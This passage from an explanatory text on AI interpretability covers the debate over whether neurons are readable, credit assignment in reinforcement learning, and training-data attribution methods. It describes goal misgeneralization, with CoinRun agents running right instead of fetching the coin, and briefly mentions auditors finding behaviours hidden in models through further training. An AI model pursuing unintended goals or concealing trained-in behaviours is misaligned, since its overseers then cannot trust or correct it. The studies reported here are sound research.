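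The trace of the actual refusal is still unambiguous, because only one network ran, but it is weaker as a justification. If another seed would have given an equally accurate network that approved the loan, the applicant was refused partly because the bank happened to start training from this seed.

### The claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now rejects much of what this account says about neurons and superposition. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the famous tangled examples and can understand most neurons in current models. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models and has a commercial interest in the question. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with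 Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest that summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the car-and-cat neuron in InceptionV1 detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and researchers took it as the model case of superposition. Cammarata objects that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, as the next layer does with the three features above. If so, the network was not storing the car feature in those neurons.

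An analyst can interpret the neuron as a V-shape detector, but this is less help in tracing a decision. The neuron alone doesn't show whether the network found a cat, because that depends on which other neurons were active.

Retraining provided a better test. The researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same, added later improvements to the architecture, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition happens because a network has too few neurons, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

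This is good evidence against superposition in that network, because the two theories predicted different results. It does not contradict the mathematics of Elhage and colleagues. Their toy features were designed to have nothing in common, so a small network could not merge them into a broader one. But a network with limited capacity can treat cars and vans as one thing, because photographs of them have a lot in common.

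For language models, the evidence in the essay is weaker. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function and another 7% had two related functions, leaving 2–4% that nobody yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results come from different models, tools and criteria, so they can't be compared directly to measure progress.

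The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining neurons that seem to have several meanings. The connection is convincing in this case because one can watch it develop during training. Without that history, a person looking for a connection will often find one, such as that people keep both cars and cats at home. Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing", and treats it as a rough guide.

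### What the critics object to

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Calling it a hunch is fair for language models, and Cammarata's own label is "a working hypothesis". It is less fair for the image networks, because retraining them was a real experiment.

Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The 0.01% is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for understanding. But it and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because they measure different things. Someone could label all 200 inner neurons of the loan network correctly and still not know how they combine to give 0.81. Cammarata accepts that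 researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken the claims too far.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), the objection is that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda's team had already given up the aim the essay tries to revive. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems with measurable results.

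### Tests since October

In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its experts at every step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of these activations therefore hardly matter on average, though switching them off could still change a particular answer a lot.

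Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and near misses would be harder to rule out. In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A description that merely sounded plausible would be unlikely to do that, so the result partly answers the dead salmon problem. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

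Shone and Dunlap (2026) found something similar in a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

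That is strong evidence against the idea that neurons are mixtures too tangled to interpret, but even a correct label can explain little. An auditor who knows that the John neuron adds "John" still has to look further back to find out why it fired, and the reason differs between the two questions. Facts were also spread across many neurons, as the older view held. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact.

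A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

Goodfire's figures for how few neurons matter came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked them on 23 open models by measuring how many of its strongest neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the optimistic view. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.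 The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, though by much less in Granite (1.4 times), where the largest model tested was only four times the size of the smallest.

The study does not test the 90% claim, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study. A model could need 286,000 neurons even if each had one clear job. The study does give an idea of how much work remains once the labels exist. A three-token refusal from the largest Gemma model would involve roughly 860,000 neuron outputs. Many of them probably don't affect whether the answer is yes or no, but the labels don't show which.

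## What reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty

The bank's loan network learned from records of past borrowers, each labeled as repaid or not repaid. Reinforcement learning has no such label for individual actions. The agent that adjusts customers' credit every month receives only the amount of money that came in, and its training has to infer from that which actions are worth repeating.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

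The basic method is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent first completes a whole run with its current policy. For each action, the training program then adds up the rewards that followed, counting later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

This total is the return, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The program then changes the weights $\theta$:

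$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more probable in situation $s_t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The baseline $b(s_t)$ is usually an estimate of the normal return from that situation. So an action becomes more probable if the return after it was better than usual, and less probable if it was worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the formula requires no knowledge of how the environment works, because the program can run the policy and observe the rewards. This is convenient for training, but it also means that the calculation includes no account of what caused the reward.

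Suppose a customer is struggling to pay. In March the agent lowers the customer's credit limit, in April it sends the statement by post instead of email, and in May it offers a repayment plan. The customer then repays, and the agent receives a reward of 1. There are no other rewards, the discount factor is 0.9 and the baseline is zero. The table shows how the update changes one weight.

| Action | Return | Slope of the log-probability for this weight | Product |
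|---|---|---|---|
| March: lower the limit | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| April: post the statement | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.180 |
| May: offer a plan | 1 | 0.3 | 0.300 |

The products add up to 0.525. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 1.1 becomes 1.10525.

Even if the posted statement made no difference to the customer, it gets a credit of 0.9, more than the lower limit gets, only because it came later. A stricter form of the update in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, multiplies each term by a further discount for how late the action came, so all three actions get 0.81. Neither version measures what the actions contributed.

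The method works anyway because the effects of irrelevant actions cancel out over many runs. Some customers who repay will have received a posted statement and others an email, so the pushes towards post and email balance on average. But training is finite, and some of these accidental pushes remain in the weights. Nobody can recover them from the result, because only the 0.00525 remains from the three months, and countless other combinations of actions and returns could have produced it. A developer could log every product in the table, but for a model with billions of weights, the log of one run would be far larger than the model.

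### How good, but not why

The credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for an outcome. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define it as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. They note that researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of credit.

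Even an optimal policy may not show which actions contributed to the reward. In one example, the first action alone decides whether the agent gets the reward, so any later action can be part of an optimal policy without contributing anything. An auditor who sees the bank's agent offer repayment plans to everyone therefore can't conclude that the plans help.

The reward also carries very little information. If it only marks an answer as right or wrong, $k$ answers to a question supply at most $k$ bits of useful signal, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model with seven billion weights on 7,500 maths problems, going through the set three times with four answers per problem. The rewards therefore supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Adjusting only 13 numbers raised the model's accuracy from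 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

An update of 13 numbers is easy to store but would explain little about any particular answer. Those 26 bytes seem unlikely to contain a method for solving maths problems, so most of the ability was probably already in the model. Someone tracing an answer would still have to look at the seven billion original weights.

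Delayed consequences make individual actions harder to justify. If the agent lowers a reliable customer's credit limit in March, the bank immediately earns less interest, but the benefit may not come until December, when the customer loses a job and has less debt to default on. A loan refusal depends on four facts about the applicant, but an explanation of the March cut must also cover what the agent would have done from April onwards and how the customer would have responded, none of which was in the input.

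Many agents have a second network, the critic, which estimates the future return and often serves as the baseline. The critic is also a neural network that someone has to interpret, so its estimates do not by themselves supply the missing reason. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) lists these intertwined opaque models among the problems that reinforcement learning adds to those of machine learning in general. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) attributes the shortage of explanation methods for agents to credit assignment, delayed rewards and training samples that depend on one another.

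### Training data that the agent made itself

The loan network's data set existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, each policy generates the data that shape the next policy, which *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) calls a "circular dependency". Suppose the agent raises the limits of a few farmers in its first month and most of them happen to default. It becomes less likely to lend to farmers, so the later records contain few farmers and little evidence that could correct the early result. A bank has this problem with any model, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But with reinforcement learning the loop repeats in every round of training, and a policy that no longer exists may have caused a gap in the final records.

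The question of how the agent would have turned out without those farmers also becomes ambiguous. One could remove their defaults, keep all the later records and train again. Or one could remove the defaults and let the agent act again, so that it collects different records. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that the two answers can have opposite signs, even in a problem with only two rounds and two options. An event can look harmful when the later data are held fixed, even though the final policy would have been worse without it.

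The second question is usually closer to what investigators want to know, but Rege also proved that they can't, in general, answer it from logs. They can if the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original run could have produced every sequence of events that the altered learner might encounter. The difference between the two answers also becomes small when the learning steps are small and the policy keeps trying all the options.

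Evidence so far suggests that this feedback can be weak in practice. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored the influence of training samples on two simulated robots, then removed groups of samples, retrained and compared the results with the scores. Scores that ignored the samples' effect on later data had correlations of 0.191 and 0.218 with the actual changes, and including that effect gave 0.192 and 0.218. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, which left little time for the feedback to build up. Correlations of about 0.2 are also too weak to rely on when tracing a single decision. *RL-IF* also reports that some samples in a lunar landing game looked harmful right after an update but helped in the long run.

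Luck in the early data can decide what an agent learns. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models in a puzzle world, grouping the attempts at each puzzle. When the right action was rare, the model in each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether it learned the action was the expected number of groups in which the action would succeed, with even odds at about 35. If an action succeeds in one group out of 1,000, a model trained on 35,000 groups might therefore learn it or might not. Two agents with the same code and reward could end up with different policies, and explaining the difference would require the record of their attempts.

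### Several goals that fit the same rewards

Even a complete record of the rewards may not show what goal the agent learned. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

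They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not determine which of the two the agents would learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

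In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment while promoting their company's remedy. Their standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

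The agent might also have learned to run to the wall at the end of each level. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But the critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. An investigator who used the critic to explain the agent's actions would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, which matches neither what the designers intended nor what the agent did.

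More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough. But the developer has to think of the wrong goal first, since they have no reason to move the coin unless they suspect that the agent is learning to go right.

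*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a more automatic approach, which concentrates training on levels with high regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. An agent that always goes right has high regret on levels where the coin is on the left, so training would keep returning to those levels. In simple grid worlds, this approach was more robust than training on random levels, but it did not always find the policy that the theory calls for.

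Brown and Young ran the largest of these later tests in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then gave 96 of the agents a second stage of training, which usually rewarded a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first.

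The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A simple ranking of the objects for each agent predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more in one of the mazes from Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So there doesn't seem to be a general rule for which feature an agent will follow, and you can't tell from the reward.

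Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. An investigator who looked only at the most recent training could therefore miss the source of a behaviour. However, Brown and Young built a model with 57 adjustable numbers that predicted agents' preferences fairly well from their training history alone. It also worked on two-stage agents when they fitted it only to one-stage agents. They used a single type of network and algorithm, though, and trained each agent only once.

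### The same obstacles in language models

Developers apply almost the same update to language models. The prompt is the situation, each token is an action and the finished answer is the trajectory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the gradient for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ as

$$\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The reward and the baseline are the same for every token in an answer, so every token in it gets the same credit. GRPO, a popular method, samples a group of answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25. Every token of a right answer then gets 0.75 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25, before GRPO rescales these values. If a right answer contains an arithmetic slip and later corrects it, training reinforces the slip as much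 as the correction.

Answers have also become very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on a hard maths competition. Runs in which a model uses tools often reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call in its third turn, dozens of correct later steps get the same penalty as the wrong call.

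Text logs may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example, which can be illustrated with a server that is in each of two states half the time. The log doesn't record the state. The model uses tool A in the first state and tool B in the second, and always succeeds. The logs would be identical whether A works in both states and B only in the second, which makes A the better tool, or B works in both and A only in the first, which makes B better. To find out, one would have to restore the server and the model to the moment before the choice and try the other tool.

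Zhang counts 56 methods proposed up to July 2026 for dividing the credit more finely. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) gives more credit to tokens that pass a lot of information on to the final answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deals with models that receive several rewards at once. It feeds the answer back through the model with and without the information behind one of the rewards, and assigns that reward mainly to the tokens whose probabilities change. These methods may well improve training, and their scores would be useful to keep in a trace. But the scores only estimate what mattered, and Zhang argues that such estimates need checking against interventions.

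As in CoinRun, the reward can be ambiguous. If an automatic check covers only the final number, sound reasoning and a lucky guess earn the same reward. Developers sometimes add rewards to improve the text itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports adding a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, because the model tended to mix languages. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Training used the sum of this reward and the others, so the total alone doesn't show how much of it came from a correct answer and how much from consistent language.

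The model also wrote its own training data. At each step of the first stage, it produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The program generated 8,192 answers at a time, each up to 32,768 tokens long, so one round could contain 268 million tokens. If the developers don't save this text, they can recreate it only by rerunning the exact version of the model that wrote it. A rounding difference that changes one token could change the answer's reward, then the weights, and then everything the model writes for the rest of training.

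## From a decision back to the training data

Suppose the bank has kept its records and wants to know which past borrowers led the loan network to refuse the applicant. More exactly, it wants to know how the output of 0.81 would have differed if training had left out one particular borrower. If the output would have been 0.80, that borrower raised the applicant's score by 0.01. Researchers use the term data attribution for this kind of scoring.

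### Training again without one borrower

The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one borrower's record, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. With 50,000 borrowers and ten minutes per run, the bank would need 347 days to test them all. For a large language model, even one extra run could cost as much as the original, and the training data may contain billions of documents.

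The comparison is also noisy, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Suppose a new seed typically moves the applicant's score by 0.02, while removing one borrower moves it by 0.0001. The bank would need about 80,000 runs with the borrower and 80,000 without just to make the random error as small as the effect. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran into this problem with ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. When they trained a network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679, a change large enough to easily hide the effect of one missing photograph.

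Fixing the seed removes most of this noise, but the answer then applies only to that training run. This suits someone tracing a past refusal, because only one network made the decision. Someone who wants to know whether training on such borrowers generally makes a network refuse applicants like this one would have to average over many seeds.

### The influence function

Statisticians have long used influence functions to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. The method calculates how the trained weights would change if one example counted for slightly more, then extrapolates to the case where it counts for nothing.

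Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R$ over $n$ examples. If an example $z$ counts for an extra amount $\epsilon$, the minimum moves by some $\Delta$, and the slope at the new minimum must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0.$$

The slope of $R$ was zero at the old minimum, so for a small move it is now about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the slope for each weight changes when any of the weights moves. Ignoring products of $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$, which are very small, leaves

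$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example normally has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing it means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the result by the slope of the loss on the test case, such as the applicant, gives the estimated change in that loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

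So a borrower has a large influence if their data moves the weights in a direction that changes the prediction for the applicant, and if moving the weights that way raises the loss on the other borrowers only slightly. The inverse Hessian accounts for the second condition.

Taking the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is equivalent to fitting a model with one weight, $\theta$. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. At that value, the slope of the loss for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimate is that removing 10 moves the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true move is −2. The difference comes from the product that the derivation ignored. Removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the exact equation is ¾Δ = −1.5, which gives Δ = −2. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be off by 0.1%.

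The last step, from the weights to the test loss, adds another error. If the test value is 5, its loss is 0.5 and the slope is −1, so the formula predicts a rise of 1.5. The real loss with a mean of 2 is 4.5, a rise of 4.

### Four children in a hospital data set

The Hessian for the loan network, which has 10,701 weights, would have about 115 million entries. Koh and Liang avoided building the full Hessian by calculating only its products with individual vectors, which takes far less computation. They compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. The estimates closely matched those results for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and had a correlation of 0.86 with them for a small neural network with 2,616 weights.

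Koh and Liang also showed how the method could find the source of an error. They used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model that predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had returned. Koh and Liang deliberately removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving three returns among four children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 of its 127 input variables had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when they calculated how much each patient in the training data had influenced one of the wrong predictions, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else.

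### Deep networks and a different question

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A deep network's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so analysts add a small constant, called damping, to make the calculation possible.

Basu and colleagues found that the estimates generally became worse as networks grew. On a small flower data set, the rank correlation with real retraining fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened each layer from 8 units to 50. (A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the examples in the right order, and 0 is no better than chance.) On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15, though the retraining itself was unreliable there.

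Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence estimates are often accurate, but for a different quantity from the one people meant to measure. That quantity is the result of starting from the trained network and raising its loss on the example, while penalising any change to its weights or its other predictions. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The table shows the rank correlation between influence estimates and three possible standards, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

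| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues point out that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled records. It is less useful to the refused applicant because it describes how the existing network would change if the bank nudged it to do worse on one borrower, and a network that had never seen that borrower could be quite different.

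### Language models and TRAK

In 2023 two projects made attribution practical for larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models to estimate the PBRF. It used EK-FAC, an approximation that breaks the Hessian into small pieces, layer by layer. According to a later summary in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the examples the method picked out often shared surface features with the model's output rather than meaning.

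TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published the same year, calculates the gradient for each training example and uses random projection to compress it into a much shorter list of numbers. It then compares these lists with the one for the output in question, adjusts for curvature, and averages the results over several trained models. Once the lists exist, scoring another output takes little computation.

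Neither method predicts retraining well. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) deleted random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For an image classifier, the better method's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.25 with the actual losses. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, which they had trained further on instructions, neither method did better than guessing.

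### Working backwards through the training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same tests. It fixes the seed and the order of the data, so that the outcome depends only on which examples are included. It then works backward through training, one step at a time, from the loss on the test case. At each step, it calculates how much that loss would change if each example in the batch had counted for slightly more, and how the loss depends on the weights before the step. Adding up each example's effects over all steps gives the exact influence function for that run, without assuming that training reached a minimum.

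It is still a straight-line estimate, like the −1.5 for the mean, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights have steady effects, and developers sometimes have to modify their procedure to make it so. Tracing one prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The bank could trace each contested refusal by its small network in under an hour, provided it can repeat the original training run exactly. For a large language model, the computation would be extremely expensive.

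Several 2026 papers have tested or extended this approach. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to trace many predictions. One backward pass can start from a weighted combination of several predictions and takes no more computation than a pass for one. If two refused applicants' scores depend on much the same borrowers in the training data, one pass may identify most of the borrowers who mattered for both.

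Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that also follow the training run but need less computation. These methods assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each step using a running average of earlier gradients. With formulas that match AdamW, the rank correlation with real retraining rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 in one setting. For the newer Llama 3.2-1B, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the largest step size they tried. Errors grew with step size and with the amount of training after the example.

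Long training runs were a serious problem for MAGIC too. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In the full run of a model with 86 million weights, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by at least 0.4% per step. Over 30,518 steps, it grew by a factor of more than 10<sup>52</sup>, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their rank correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

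Most of the high scores in this field therefore come from short runs or extra training of an existing model. No one has shown that the method works for the full training of a large language model, which gives the model most of its knowledge.

Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, where the rank correlation was at most 0.09. The broad kinds of text that mattered stayed the same. When they removed all the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which probably explains part of the difference. An investigator could more safely say that worked examples taught the model arithmetic than that a particular page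 did.

### Facts with many sources

Even perfect leave-one-out scores can miss a cause. If 50 documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, deleting any one of them may change nothing. Each document then gets a score close to zero, even though the model would not know the fact if all 50 were deleted.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution on repeated facts. They taught a language model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of those documents. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout because the invented names made the right documents easy to spot.

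Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the usual loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient is 1% as large as it would be with a loss based on the odds. The most informative tokens therefore add almost nothing to the total. Using the odds-based loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

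Real facts are harder to trace to the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without chosen sentences, then checked whether influence functions could find the sentences that had made the difference. When they tested one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. When they tested facts learned from Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and many mentioned only one.

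Removing the relevant sentences from the training data did not always stop the models from answering correctly, either. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that linked the two names, and many that mentioned just one, but accuracy on these facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Their search missed some sentences, and the models may also have got some answers from indirect evidence or lucky guesses.

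Since the methods disagree, the choice of method can decide the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. A bank accused of learning from discriminatory records, for example, could report only the method that gives those records low scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers delete or reweight the data. The safest check is to remove the suspected group of records, retrain the model and see whether the decision changes.

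### Matching the words

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for passages from the model's answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It highlights passages that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

Text matching is fast and easy for a user to check, but a match does not prove that the model learned the answer from that document. If an answer says that Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", the search might find thousands of documents with that phrase, most of them about other people. The model could have learned it from any of them, or put it together from documents that never use it. A long and unusual passage is better evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce one by coincidence. Lee and colleagues call text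 matching corroborative, in contrast to contributive methods, which estimate what would have happened without the data.

An influential example also does not have to resemble the output. In one of Koh and Liang's tests, a photograph of a dog was among the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish, and a search for similar pictures would have missed it.

### What outsiders can't see

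| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Text matching | The training text, in searchable form |
| Influence functions and TRAK | The training examples and the weights |
| MAGIC | The examples, the starting weights, the order of the batches and the means to repeat the run |
| Leave-one-out retraining | The same as MAGIC, and enough computing power for many runs |

Someone who can only send questions to a commercial model has none of these. Publishing the weights helps, but many developers who release them keep the training data private. An outsider can still try to get the model to recite a document. If it reproduces a long passage, the passage was probably in the data, but even if it doesn't, the document may have been there and shaped other answers.

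The company itself may not know where its data has gone. Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, cite an estimate from a leaked Facebook memo that tracking all internal uses of personal data would take five years and hundreds of person-years of work. They propose a protocol, OTRACE, that would let people see which companies hold their data, for what purpose and under what terms. If the bank had bought its borrower records from other lenders, a past borrower could use a system like this to find out that the bank had their records, but not what the network learned from them.

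Documenting the data set as a whole takes less work than attribution, and the documentation can be published without the records. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe why someone created a data set, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. A datasheet can't show which borrowers moved the applicant's score, and readers have to trust whoever wrote it. But it can provide information that influence scores can't. In the hospital example, the scores identified the four children whose records had caused the model's error, but they couldn't reveal the 20 children whom the researchers had removed, because only records in the training data get a score. A datasheet that described the filtering would have explained the error, and even a count of patients by age would have given a warning before anyone trained the model.

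## Scoring which inputs mattered

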